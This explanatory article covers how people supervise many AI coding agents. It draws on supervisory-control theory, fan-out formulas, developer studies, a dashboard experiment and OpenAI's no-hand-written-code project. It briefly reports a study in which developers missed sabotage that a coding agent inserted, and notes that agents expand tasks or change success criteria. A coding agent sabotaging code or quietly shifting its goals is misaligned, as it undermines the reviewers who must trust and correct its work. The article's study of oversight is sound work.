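# Managing many AI agents: delegation, oversight and the skills people keep

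## What supervising AI agents involves

An AI agent is a language model that uses ordinary software tools, such as a search engine, a file editor or a terminal for running commands, over many steps to finish a task. During 2025 and 2026, companies began giving agents work that used to take an employee hours or days. This changed the employee's role, but someone still has to choose the task, define success, notice when the agent goes wrong and decide whether to accept the result. Managing agents means doing this for several at once, and a large company may have thousands running.

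Most of the ideas that help with supervising AI agents are older than language models. Decades ago, engineers who studied autopilots, power stations and remotely operated robots asked how one person can direct machines that mostly run themselves. Their vocabulary applies well to AI agents, though not perfectly.

### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot answers a question and stops, and the person judges the answer and does whatever comes next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, 2026) describes how this changed as the company's staff used its own Claude models. Between 2023 and 2025, staff asked chatbots for short pieces of code and copied the output into their editors. The coding agents that followed could write and edit whole files. Current agents also run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents.

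One of Anthropic's examples gives a sense of what delegation now looks like. A routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text for context and access to the computing cluster. Claude worked through the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes, reproduced the fault and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates that the work would normally take two to three days. Anthropic presumably chose this example because it went well.

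In practice, an agent differs from a chatbot because a person gives it a goal and it finds the method. A person using a chatbot reads each answer before acting on it. An agent acts on its own intermediate results, so a mistake at the third step can affect the next forty steps before anyone looks.

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness is whatever surrounds the model and turns its text into action: the tools, the documents that describe the project, the permissions, and the automatic checks that run on its work. Two agents built on the same model can behave very differently if one has thorough tests and no access to customer data, while the other has a live database password and no tests. Improving the harness is often the best use of a supervisor's effort, because a rule in the harness applies to every agent that uses it, while a correction typed to one agent applies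 once.

Orchestration means dividing a job among several agents and combining their results. A person can do it by hand, with a window open for each agent. Software can also do it, and often that software is another agent that starts the others.

### How long an agent can work alone

The usual measure of an agent's independence is its time horizon, a measure from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models on software tasks. The time horizon is the length of task, in the time a person would need, that a model completes half the time. Anthropic, using METR's measure, puts Claude Opus 3 at about four minutes in March 2024, Claude Sonnet 3.7 at about an hour and a half a year later, and Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours a year after that. The last increase is eightfold, or three doublings in twelve months, which fits Anthropic's statement that the time horizon now doubles roughly every four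 months. It previously doubled every seven months.

The hours measure how long a task takes a person, and the agent may finish much sooner. Because a model succeeds only about half the time at the limit of its horizon, a manager who hands out ten such tasks should expect about five failures and can't tell from the figure which five. According to Anthropic, the trend looks the same at 80% reliability, but the tasks that a model completes that dependably are shorter.

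In 2026, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and added that this was near the top of what it could measure without new tasks. A result like that could come from a model with a 20-hour horizon or one with a 100-hour horizon. Anthropic also measures success on real work. On the most open-ended tasks its staff gave to Claude, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if another Claude model judges that the agent clearly did the job without needing correction. Neither measure shows how long a company can safely leave an agent alone with the company's systems.

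### Sheridan's five stages

Engineers use the term "supervisory control" for directing and checking an automated system without operating it by hand. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop of nine specialists, traces the term to an analogy with managing people. A manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and then summarize the results. The more intelligent the staff, the less the manager needs to be involved. The same relationship holds when a computer takes the place of the staff.

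Thomas Sheridan, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, divided the supervisor's work into five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. If an agent were moving a shop's customer records into a new database, the supervisor would plan the move, instruct the agent, monitor its work, intervene if something went wrong, and use what they learned to plan the next task.

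- Plan: the supervisor decides what the agent should do, what it must leave alone and when it should stop.
- Teach: she turns the plan into instructions. With an AI agent this means a specification, a written statement of the goal, the limits and the test of success.
- Monitor: she watches the work proceed and makes small adjustments.
- Intervene: she stops the agent to give it new instructions, or finishes the job herself, perhaps because it has begun to merge customers who share a surname.
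- Learn: she works out what the episode means for the next plan.

The lists differ a little from text to text. Sheridan's *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (1984) explains "teach" as giving commands and includes a sixth function, discovering that the machine has failed or finished. Listing this function separately seems sensible for software agents, since an agent that has stopped can look much the same on a screen as one that is still thinking.

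Three loops connect the stages, and they run at different speeds. The fastest stays within monitoring, where the supervisor continually makes small adjustments. The intermediate loop runs from intervening back to teaching, and the slowest runs from learning to planning. A busy supervisor can most easily skip the slowest loop, but then has to correct the same mistake every week.

How much a supervisor checks depends on trust, and Sheridan and Hennessy point out that her behaviour depends on how trustworthy the system seems to her, whatever its real reliability. A supervisor who trusts a system too little spends time on low-level checks and beyond some point would rather do the job herself. Supervisors can also trust a system too much. Sheridan and Hennessy cite an experiment in which relative novices handed a task to a computer algorithm even though readily available evidence showed that they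 did it better and faster themselves.

An AI agent has much more freedom in how to reach its goal than an autopilot has in holding a pilot's course, so its supervisor must judge a method she did not choose. For that reason, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, doubted that Sheridan's five stages would fit coding agents unchanged. After watching developers at work, they rearranged the stages into seven.

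### How many agents one person can direct

Fan-out is the number of agents that one person can keep usefully at work. The idea comes from robotics. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time a person must spend to get it going again. Each robot therefore takes up this share of the person's time:

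attention share = interaction effort / (interaction effort + neglect time)

If one robot takes a seventh of a person's time, the person can run seven, so fan-out is the same fraction turned upside down:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction effort) / interaction effort = neglect time / interaction effort + 1

If an AI agent works unattended for 30 minutes and then needs 5 minutes of attention, one person can supervise seven agents (30 ÷ 5 + 1). If each result takes 15 minutes to check instead, that number falls to three, and each agent would have to work alone for 90 minutes to bring it back to seven. Longer unattended runs therefore do little to raise this number if the finished work takes proportionately longer to understand.

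Olsen and Wood omit the plus one in *Fan-out* because they count the robots that are active at a given moment. A factory robot stands idle during set-up, unlike a car, which moves the whole time its driver is steering. AI agents often resemble the factory robot because they wait while a person reads their work. In the first example, the person has seven agents in rotation, six of which are running at any moment.

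Olsen and Wood tested their version with simulated robots that searched a maze. Eight people competed for prize money, each using 18 robots to find ten targets. All the robots had the same controls and differed only in how they handled obstacles. With robots that halted at the first obstacle, people kept 1.5 of them active on average. With robots that planned a path around whatever their sensors could see, the average was 5.1, and it rose to 9.1 in a maze with fewer obstacles. A person's fan-out therefore depends on the agent and on the difficulty of the task.

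A high fan-out also does not necessarily mean high output, so a company cannot show how much it gets done just by reporting how many agents each employee runs. When Olsen and Wood varied the speed of one type of robot, people kept 4.4 of the slowest robots active but only 1.6 of the fastest, which moved five times as quickly. The smaller number of fast robots covered more ground.

### What the formula leaves out

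The formula assumes that each agent needs a fixed amount of attention. Olsen and Goodrich doubt this, because interaction effort has several parts and some of them grow with the number of robots. The person must choose which robot to help next, recall its situation, plan what it should do, and turn the plan into instructions. Good automatic alerts can reduce the effort of choosing. Olsen and Goodrich compare a bad alert system to security cameras that pick out movement for a guard and, in a windstorm, keep showing him trees. The effort of recovering context is harder to reduce, and they suspect that it limits fan-out more than anything else does, however capable the robots become. If switching raises the time per visit from five minutes to eight, the number of agents one person can manage falls from seven to fewer than five.

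Waiting is missing too. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, a study of unmanned aircraft, added it to the formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

An aircraft may wait because several need help at once and form a queue, or because the operator doesn't realise it needs help. To measure these delays, Cummings and Mitchell had 12 people, most of them with piloting experience, each guide four simulated drones through 30-minute missions. The software's help ranged from showing a plain table of times to arming and firing by itself unless the operator objected within 30 seconds.

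Unnoticed problems delayed the drones more than queues did. Drones waited an average of 264 seconds when nobody had noticed they needed help, compared with 35 seconds in a queue. Unnoticed problems caused 63% of all delay in the quieter sessions and 72% in the busier ones. The researchers counted these delays only when the operator was doing nothing else, so the operators were free to help but did not know they were needed. Including waiting time lowered the predicted number of drones per person by 36% in the most automated mode and by up to 67% in the others.

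If each agent sits unnoticed for ten minutes after it finishes or gets stuck, the same correction reduces the earlier example from seven agents to three (30 divided by 15, plus one). The formula also assumes the person is busy every minute of the day, but Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70% of the time performed markedly worse. Applying that 70% limit to the original seven agents gives about five.

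The study had only twelve participants, three at each level of automation, and the paper warns against applying its figures to other fields. The direction of the error is more reliable than its size. The drones in the study were identical and independent, but AI agents often work on different tasks, which makes switching between them harder. Several agents may also be changing the same code, so that one agent builds on another's error.

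The model also treats a late discovery only as lost time. An operator can see on a map that a drone has strayed into a danger zone, but an agent that has misunderstood its task can make steady, plausible progress in the wrong direction. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that quickly approaches its target while heading into a dead end, and it would do well on any measure of current progress.

### Amdahl's law

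Suppose a company solves these problems and its agents write code ten times faster than its staff did. How much faster does the company deliver software? Amdahl's law, which comes from the design of computers, gives the answer. If a share p of a process becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 40 spent on coding and 60 on deciding what to build, reviewing, testing with customers and releasing. If coding becomes ten times faster, it takes 4 hours and the project takes 64, which makes the project about 1.6 times faster. Even instant coding would leave 60 hours of work, a speed-up of less than 1.7 times. That saves only four more hours, and a modest improvement in the other work would save more.

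The law also makes the optimistic assumption that the remaining work stays the same size. If agents produce more code than people used to, people have more to check. Ten more hours of review would raise the total in the example to 74 hours and reduce the speed-up to about 1.35. Anthropic reports that human code review became a new bottleneck at the company as the volume of code grew. It adds that employees working with its models now come up with far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue.

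### The ironies of automation

Fan-out and Amdahl's law both push people to spend less attention on each piece of work. *Ironies of Automation*, a paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), describes how this affects them. It opens with an observation from Bibby and colleagues that even a highly automated system, such as an electric power network, needs people to supervise, adjust, maintain and improve it. Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate, which leaves the person to watch and to take over when something rare goes wrong. Taking over well requires the skill of somebody who does the job regularly, but the automation has removed that regular practice.

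An AI agent's mistakes become harder to catch as the agent becomes more reliable. Suppose a reviewer reads ten changes a day from an agent. If one change in ten is faulty, she finds a mistake most days and stays in practice. If one in a thousand is faulty, she meets a mistake about every hundred working days, and in between she learns mainly that checking turns up nothing. The second agent is much better, but she is more likely to miss each mistake it makes.

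Cummings and Mitchell also list complacency and the decay of skill among the measurable drawbacks of even partial automation. Sheridan and Hennessy add that layers of automation hide the lower levels from the supervisor, which is efficient in normal operation but makes it very hard to work out what is happening in an emergency. Anthropic quotes an anonymous employee who describes days when everything breaks for no apparent reason, and the realisation that "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That is one person's remark, but it comes from a company whose staff have had to correct Claude less and less over the past year.

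The comparison with power stations has limits. A faulty software change can often be reversed, and a reviewer usually has hours to respond rather than the seconds a pilot has. An organisation can also make people practise, as airlines do with simulators, but it cannot assume that they will keep their skills without practice. A developer who wrote code for fifteen years before delegating can draw on that experience when an agent fails, but someone who begins a career by supervising agents cannot. Researchers have begun to run trials of how working with AI affects skill.

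## How developers supervise coding agents, and how many at once

Programmers began delegating to AI agents earlier than most other workers, so much of what researchers know about supervising agents comes from watching software developers. Park and colleagues, most of them at KAIST, a South Korean university, observed 19 experienced developers and built a seven-stage framework that describes where a developer's attention goes during a task. Other researchers have begun to measure how many agents a developer can follow and how tiring the work is.

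### Watching developers on their own projects

Each developer in the KAIST study brought a task from a real project, such as repairing order bugs in a trading system or building a web game. They worked on it for about 40 minutes with their usual agent, sharing their screen and thinking aloud. The researchers then showed them Sheridan's stages, told them they need not follow these, and asked them to draw a diagram of how they supervised the agent. The researchers built a draft framework from the first eight sessions and checked it against each of the other 11, which led them to drop one stage and add one loop.

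They then looked for the same stages in public discussions. They collected 41,757 posts written between mid-May and mid-August 2026 in three Reddit communities for programmers. They used a language model to find posts about AI in software development and mark passages that fitted a stage, then kept the 102 threads with the most marked passages. These threads had 12,912 comments in total. From 30 of them, picked at random, the researchers selected 1,114 quotations by hand and assigned each to a stage.

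| Stage | What the developer does | What comes next | Reddit quotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | Sets the goal, the limits and the test of success, often over several drafts | Monitor or wait | 204 |
| Monitor | Watches the agent work and sometimes sends a comment without stopping it | Review, or a new plan if the approach is wrong | 73 |
| Wait | Leaves the agent running and does something else | Monitor or review | 74 |
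| Review | Compares the finished work with what she wanted | Teach, manual fix, update assets or the next plan | 366 |
| Teach | Tells the agent what to correct | Monitor or wait, then review | 127 |
| Manual fix | Makes the correction herself | Review | 40 |
| Update assets | Saves a lesson in a file or automatic check for future tasks | Plan | 230 |

### Why the stages changed

Sheridan's supervisor made a plan and then translated it into commands the machine could carry out. A coding agent can act on the developer's plan as written, so there is often no separate translation step. One participant said that "the planning itself was the teaching". Another usually wrote down the situation, the criteria for success and the things to watch out for.

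Anything missing from the plan is therefore also missing from the agent's instructions. Suppose a developer asks for a page of overdue invoices and doesn't say whether an invoice due today counts. The agent will choose one answer and carry on, and she may find out only when she sees the page. Developers therefore revise the plan several times, often asking the agent or a second model to criticise the draft. Teaching remains in the framework as correction after a review, and one participant said most of his corrections supplied something he had left out.

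The study made waiting a separate stage because participants insisted that it differed from monitoring. While an agent ran, some read its reasoning and watched the commands it issued. Others left it alone. One used the time to plan the next task, and another sometimes watched YouTube. A developer who waits without monitoring can start a second agent, but she gives up the chance to catch the first one's mistakes early.

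Review became a separate stage for a related reason. Sheridan counted assessing results as part of monitoring, which makes sense when a machine's results appear while the operator watches. A developer returning to a finished task has to judge all of it at once. Participants inspected the changed lines, ran tests and tried the new feature, usually in more than one pass. One first checked how many tests passed, then clicked around the feature at random to see whether it broke.

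After a review, the developer can correct the work by prompting the agent again or by editing it by hand. A new prompt is quick to write but means another wait before the next review, while a manual fix goes straight back to review. Participants fixed things by hand when the change was small or when they expected further prompting to go badly.

In Sheridan's version, learning changed what the supervisor knew. The developers also stored what they learned in project instruction files that the agent reads at the start of later tasks. The learning stage is optional, and the developers skipped it after some tasks.

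### Where the effort goes

A third of the Reddit quotations concern review and about 7% concern monitoring. These shares reflect what people chose to write about, so they don't show how much time developers spend on each activity. People may rarely mention manual fixes because they are routine, while tips about instruction files are easy to share. The sample also leans towards enthusiasts. Of the 102 threads, 70 came from a community devoted to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and six came from the one community that requires professional experience.

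In the quotations, Park and colleagues found three demands that recur throughout a task. Developers have to keep the agent's work in line with their intent, since agents may expand the task or change the criteria along the way. They have to enforce quality standards, because a feature can work and still contain, for instance, duplicated code. They also have to understand code that they did not write.

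The researchers also found three ways developers cope. One is to put more effort into the plan. Some developers list the files an agent may change and the behaviour it must preserve, and one recommended stating in a single line when the task is finished, for example when a particular test passes and nothing outside a named file has changed.

Developers also delegate some supervision to other agents. Some use a model from a different company to review the first agent's code, or run separate reviews for security, missing tests and needless complexity. A few build a loop in which one agent writes code and another criticises it, repeating until the critic finds nothing wrong.

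The remaining strategy is to turn a repeated correction into a permanent rule or check. One developer, tired of writing the same review comments, built a program that checks for those faults before the code is added to the project. Developers on Reddit said that an agent may give a written rule less weight as its working memory fills up, while a hook, a small program that runs automatically at a fixed point, runs every time.

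These strategies can work against the third demand. A developer whose agents review one another has less to read, and so has fewer chances to learn how the code works. Some Reddit users guarded against this. One periodically rewrote a risky function without the agent to keep a mental map of the system.

Park and colleagues did not test whether any of these practices works. One Reddit user wrote that a good plan let agents run for days without interruption, but no one gave the same agents the same job with a less detailed plan. The researchers suggest future experiments to test, for example, whether more planning reduces later correction and whether review by agents improves the code. They acknowledge that 40 minutes is a short time to observe projects that last months, that people may work differently when someone is watching, and that seeing Sheridan's stages first may have influenced the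 diagrams. The framework is therefore better evidence of what experienced developers do than of what a new supervisor should copy.

### The shortcuts developers take in review

A year before the Reddit posts, researchers at Microsoft asked developers similar questions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. It describes four forms of oversight: setting controls before a task, planning jointly with the agent, monitoring it in real time and reviewing the result. The interviewers asked what people did before, during and after an agent's run, so the order of these forms partly reflects their questions.

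In both studies, developers planned carefully and did little live monitoring, though probably for different reasons. The Microsoft interviewees gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, and Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that this made monitoring seem unnecessary. Some of the Reddit users in 2026 left agents running for hours or days. A developer who doesn't monitor a three-minute task loses at most three minutes, but a misunderstanding at the start of an overnight run can waste the night.

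Developers in the studies also responded differently when an agent went off course. Some KAIST participants sent a comment while the agent kept working. One developer in the Microsoft interviews had found that agents did not recover from a correction, so she stopped them, rewrote the prompt and started again.

Dhanorkar and colleagues looked more closely at how people review, and found four shortcuts:

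- Developers judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it.
- They accepted code because it passed its tests.
- They skimmed the code, or the agent's summary of it, for anything that looked odd.
- In unfamiliar territory they trusted the agent. One developer shipped a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He read every line, and the lines "looked legit".

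The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, and people probably could not keep up without some of them, but some are more reliable than others. An agent drafts its plan before it does the work, so the plan cannot show what the agent actually did. Tests give better evidence, but only about the behaviour they cover, and developers sometimes let the agent write them. One interviewee argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, nobody would need to read the code. Another felt safer when two different agents gave similar answers, although two models can share a mistaken assumption.

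Not every developer took shortcuts. One read and approved every line because decisions his colleagues made in meetings depended on his knowing exactly how the code worked. Each correction added work for careful reviewers, who felt they had to check everything again because an agent that fixes one fault may also change other parts of the code.

### How many agents people run

Both studies mainly describe one developer supervising one task. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 researchers and developers who were experienced at running several agents at once. The interviews took place in June 2026 at the researchers' own organisation, Microsoft Research. Eight participants said they usually had three sessions open, and most of the group worked with two to four. The most sessions each person had run at once ranged from three to eight, except for one person who could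 send small, separate problems to 20 sessions in the cloud.

People usually started a second agent because the first was busy and they had nothing to do. All 14 said that the extra agents brought extra work. One went back to a window and could not remember what he had asked its agent to do. Another let agents do overlapping work on the same code and spent more time reconciling the results than doing the jobs one at a time would have taken.

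Developers most consistently missed errors and requests for clarification, the two signals that need an immediate response. They would return to a session and find that the agent had stopped some time ago to ask a question. Cummings and Mitchell's drone operators had the same difficulty.

Developers cannot solve this by reading everything. Long and colleagues cite a measurement that coding agents produce 34 to 47 tokens a second, a token being roughly three-quarters of a word. An adult reads about five tokens a second, so a single agent writes at least six times as fast as a person can read, and someone following three agents is mostly glancing at their output.

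### An experiment with a dashboard

Long and colleagues then built a tool, also called ParallelPilot, that does some of this monitoring for developers. It reads a list of tickets (written requests for software changes) and identifies which can run at the same time and which would change the same file. It also keeps summaries of each session. A dashboard shows each agent as a card that turns yellow and blinks when the agent has a question.

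In August 2026 the researchers tested ParallelPilot on 16 developers from the same company. All had run agents in parallel before, but 15 rated themselves as beginners or only somewhat experienced at it. Each developer spent 20 minutes on each of two small, unfinished apps, one for dating and one for shopping, with six tickets per app. For one app they used ParallelPilot with Copilot, a Microsoft coding assistant. For the other they used Copilot alone, and could still open several sessions, ask it for a plan and keep notes. The researchers varied which app and which condition came first.

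Recordings and logs supplied these results:

| Measured | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents in use at one time | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tickets completed, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
| Tickets completed per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| People who finished all six | 8 of 16 | 14 of 16 |

The rate of work rose by 63%. The researchers compared the recordings with the code to confirm that each completed ticket matched a real change, but they did not ask participants to review or merge code. The experiment therefore measured how fast people got agents to produce work that looked finished, not how much of it was correct.

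The next results are what participants reported about themselves, mostly on a scale from one to seven:

| Self-reported | Copilot alone | With ParallelPilot |
|---|---|---|
| Agents they would feel comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |
| Mental effort of tracking every agent | 4.63 | 2.75 |
| Noticing when an agent finished or needed them | 3.63 | 6.19 |
| Feeling in control of the agents | 3.94 | 4.31 |
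| Success in redirecting an agent | 3.94 | 4.13 |

The last two differences were too small to distinguish from chance, though with 16 people a modest improvement would be hard to detect. The rise from 2.56 to 4.00 agents is a prediction that relative beginners made after 20 minutes with a new tool, in a study run by the tool's makers. The rise in agents actually used is more trustworthy because it comes from the logs, but it is based on each person's peak, so someone who had three agents running for one minute scored the same as someone who kept three busy throughout.

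The tickets also limited how many agents could run at once. In each app, two tickets changed the same file, two had to be done in order and two were independent, so at most four could be worked on in parallel without causing a conflict or starting before a ticket they depended on. The average peak of 3.25 was close to that limit, so the experiment can't show how many agents people would run if they had more separate work to hand out.

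Interviews after the sessions suggest why people didn't feel more in control. A blinking card showed that an agent was stuck, but to help it they still had to understand what it had done. Some had kept up with the agents' work by doing the tedious checking that the tool took over. One said she had been "giving up my internal representation" of the work. Another tended to keep moving forward and ask fewer questions. When the researchers asked which set-up made the agents' output easier to verify, nine of the 16 saw no difference, four chose ParallelPilot and three chose Copilot alone.

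### How tiring it is

ParallelPilot's users reported less effort, but only for 20 minutes at a time. The phrase "AI brain fry", meaning a kind of mental fatigue, comes from a survey about longer use. *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026), a Boston Consulting Group (BCG) study by Julie Bedard, Matthew Kropp and colleagues in the *Harvard Business Review*, surveyed 1,488 people who worked at large American companies. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026), 14% of those who used AI said they had experienced this fatigue at some point, and the people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents.

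ITPro reported that 26% of people in marketing had brain fry, compared with 18% in software engineering. The rate among managers and leaders was about 9%. Experience delegating to people may help managers, or they may use fewer AI tools.

The survey is also the source of a claim that people should not use more than about three tools at once. The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*, a newsletter that interviewed one of the researchers, reported that productivity starts to drop after people work with "3 or more AI tools simultaneously". Long and colleagues' interviewees usually ran a similar number of sessions, but the survey's figure counts tools. A person might use a chatbot, a search assistant and a transcription service without supervising any agents, or supervise ten agents through one tool. A survey of this kind also can't show that using more tools causes the drop in productivity. Bedard told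 Axios that her team had seen the problem in people whom others regarded as high performers, and such people may already have had heavier workloads.

Experiments can provide better evidence about cause, though the available ones use assistants that help with a single piece of code. In *When Help Hurts*, presented at CHI 2026, a conference on how people use computers, Guangrui Fan and colleagues gave 60 people three Python programming tasks, with no AI or with one of three ways of using the same model. According to the CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, AI help lowered the immediate workload and made people faster and more accurate, but it also gave them more to check.

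Fan and colleagues measured this checking from behaviour, using an index of verification load that combined failed runs, the time before the code first compiled, the amount of rewriting, pauses, and switches between activities. Stress and fatigue rose over the three tasks, and the index accounted for part of the rise. Most of the evidence comes from a single session, so it can't show whether people adapt over weeks.

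*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased the workload of people reading Java code. The increase was about the same for short and long code, and familiarity with Java did not prevent it. The researchers attribute the increase to the reader having to both understand the code and compare the assistant's statements with her own understanding.

These two results are compatible because the tasks differ. An assistant that writes code removes some of the programmer's work, but someone reading code must still understand it, however much help she gets. Supervising an agent involves both, since the agent takes over the writing and the developer has more to read. In *The Psychological Costs of Artificial Intelligence Adoption in Software Engineering* (2026), one participant said that AI had not eased his mental load, because he had to go through the output line by line and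 was "accountable for it". Such accounts can't show how common the problem is, but they describe effort that a better dashboard would not remove.

### Checking the fan-out formula

The fan-out formula from robotics estimates how many agents one person can manage by dividing the time an agent can work unattended by the time it then needs attention, and adding one. People in Long and colleagues' interviews usually ran three agents at once, which implies that each agent works unattended for twice as long as it needs attention. Running 20 agents would require a ratio of 19 to one, which may be plausible for small, separate problems like those the one person with 20 sessions delegated.

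The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much time each agent required in the ParallelPilot experiment. Participants used Copilot agents in both conditions, so this estimate assumes that an agent could work unattended for ten minutes in each. The peak of 2.31 agents without the tool then implies about 7.6 minutes of attention and unnoticed waiting per cycle. The peak of 3.25 with the tool implies about 4.4 minutes, roughly two-fifths less. Since the tool was designed to reveal stuck agents and restore lost context, the reduction is weak support for Cummings and Mitchell's argument that waiting belongs in the formula. The support is weak because the agent counts are peaks and the ten minutes are assumed, not measured.

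The experiment left out code review, which developers on Reddit discussed most. If reading each result properly added five minutes, the 4.4 minutes would become 9.4, and the same calculation would give about two agents instead of 3.25.

The formula also treats the attention an agent needs as a property of the agent and the task, although the developer largely decides it. With the same software and tickets, a developer who reads every line may manage two agents, while one who looks only at the test results may manage six. The second developer has the higher fan-out, but the formula has no term for the mistakes she misses. Long and colleagues cite a study in which 94% of more than 100 developers failed to notice sabotage that a coding agent had inserted, most often because they had barely reviewed the code.

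The formula leaves out two further limits. A developer with four separable tasks can't use a fifth agent, however little attention each one needs. Fatigue builds up over a day, so the number of agents someone can manage for 20 minutes may be too high by the afternoon. Nobody has yet measured how many agents developers can supervise for a full working day while also checking whether the code they accept is correct.

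## A product at OpenAI with no hand-written code

The developers in those studies could always take over from an agent and edit the code by hand. In late August 2025, a small team at OpenAI gave up that option when it started a new product in an empty repository, the shared store of a project's code and its history. The engineers agreed to write none of the code themselves. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would write the application, tests, documentation and the team's internal tools.

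Ryan Lopopolo (2026) reported in *Harness engineering* that, after five months, three engineers had directed Codex to produce about a million lines of code and had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code, submitted for checking before they are added). He said the average was 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day and rose as the team grew to seven. Hundreds of OpenAI employees and some outside testers had used the product. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

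Lopopolo works on new products for Frontier, OpenAI's platform for running agents inside businesses. In *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, an April 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, he explained the rule by saying that if he could not write code, he could do his job only by getting the agent to do it. The team therefore had to fix each failure by improving the harness.

### Why progress was slow at first

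Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half, the work went ten times slower than if he had done it himself. When the engineers asked for a whole feature, Codex could not put the pieces together. They learned to break a goal into smaller blocks, have Codex build each one, and use the finished blocks for harder tasks. When Codex failed, they usually asked what it lacked, such as a tool or a written rule, and had Codex add it, rather than telling it to try harder.

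Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), the write-up of a June interview, gives an example of this habit. Early on, Codex passed Lopopolo the jobs it could not do. Whenever it asked for the same thing twice, he built a tool so it would not have to ask again.

In his February post, Lopopolo blames the slow start on the environment, not on Codex. On the podcast, he recalls that the early model was much less capable than its successors. The team switched to several new models during the project, so its later speed came from both a better harness and better models, and its figures can't show how much each contributed.

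### A map instead of a manual

Codex reads an instruction file called AGENTS.md at the start of each task. The team first tried to put everything an agent might need into this one file, and Lopopolo lists four reasons why that failed:

- The file took up room in the agent's working memory, which left less for the task and the code.
- With so many rules marked as important, agents could not tell which ones mattered for the task.
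- People stopped maintaining the file, and old rules sat beside current ones.
- No automatic check could tell whether one long block of text was complete or up to date.

The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that works like a table of contents. It points to a folder of documents containing design decisions, product specifications, a description of the database and a grade for the quality of each part of the product. An agent changing the sign-up process can use the file to find the specification for new users without opening the other documents.

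The team therefore keeps specifications and plans in the repository with the code. For a small change, the agent writes a short plan and discards it afterwards. For complex work, it keeps a plan in the repository with a log of progress and decisions, so an agent that takes over later can see what has happened. The team also adds knowledge that used to be kept elsewhere. If engineers settle a design question in a chat thread, Codex can't see the answer until somebody puts it in the repository. One document lists the team's members, its customers and its goals for the next 12 months.

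Documents like these go out of date, so the team checks them automatically. Programs test whether the documents are structured and linked to one another correctly. An agent also runs regularly to find passages that no longer match the code and propose corrections.

In a 2026 conference talk, also called *Harness Engineering*, Lopopolo warned that approving a plan without reading it can commit the agent to bad instructions. He recommended reviewing an important plan carefully as a separate document. For other work, he would write a clear request and let the agent start.

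Lopopolo also told Tessl that it is often easier to build something first and write the specification afterwards. The team did this with Symphony, its system for running many agents. One agent wrote a specification from the existing code, and another built a new version from the specification alone. A third agent compared the two versions and suggested changes to the specification. The team repeated the cycle until the specification reliably produced the same system. This is a good way to find what a specification leaves out, because an omission will usually appear as a difference between the versions, but it can't show whether the original design was good.

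### Access to the running application

As Codex produced more code, the engineers could not test it all themselves, and their testing became the slow part of the process, as Amdahl's law would predict. So the team let Codex test the product. For each change, Codex can start a separate copy of the application, click through it and take screenshots. It can reproduce a fault, change the code, restart the copy and check again.

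Codex can also search that copy's logs (the records a program writes as it runs) and its metrics, such as response times. So an engineer can ask for a service that starts in under 800 milliseconds, and Codex can measure whether it does. Lopopolo says single runs regularly last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep.

By February 2026, Codex could complete a whole repair from one prompt. It could reproduce the reported bug, record a video of it, fix it, record a second video of the working version, open a pull request, answer comments and merge the change. It would involve a person only when the task needed judgement. Lopopolo warns that this depends heavily on how the team built this repository, and that other teams should not expect it without a similar investment.

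### Turning taste into automatic checks

Code can work and still be hard to change. Experienced engineers have a sense of what good code looks like, often called taste, which they usually pass on by commenting on one another's work. The OpenAI team tried to write its taste down as rules that software can enforce.

The strictest rules concern structure. Code for each area of the product, such as settings, is divided into a fixed series of layers, from data definitions to the screen the user sees. Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction, which limits how far the effects of a change can spread. Lopopolo says companies usually wait until they have hundreds of engineers before adopting a structure this rigid, but he thinks agents need it from early on. By the time of his conference talk, the repository had 750 packages, so an agent could usually make a change after reading only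 a small part of the code.

Linters, which are programs that check code for faults without running it, enforce many of the rules. Codex wrote the team's linters too. The team writes the error messages to explain how to fix a fault as well as identify it, so the agent gets the instruction when it needs it. An ordinary linter might report only that a network call has no time limit. The table gives some of the rules.

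| What the engineers wanted | Rule | How the team applies it |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of the product that stay separate | Code may depend on other layers in one direction only | Linters and tests reject violations |
| Files that fit in an agent's working memory | No file may exceed a set length | A linter rejects longer files |
| No requests that hang indefinitely | Every network call needs a time limit | The reliability guide requires it, and a linter can check for it |
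| One version of each common function | Use the shared package | Linters and recurring agents look for copies |
| No guesses about the form of data | Check data where it enters the program | Recurring agents look for violations and propose fixes |

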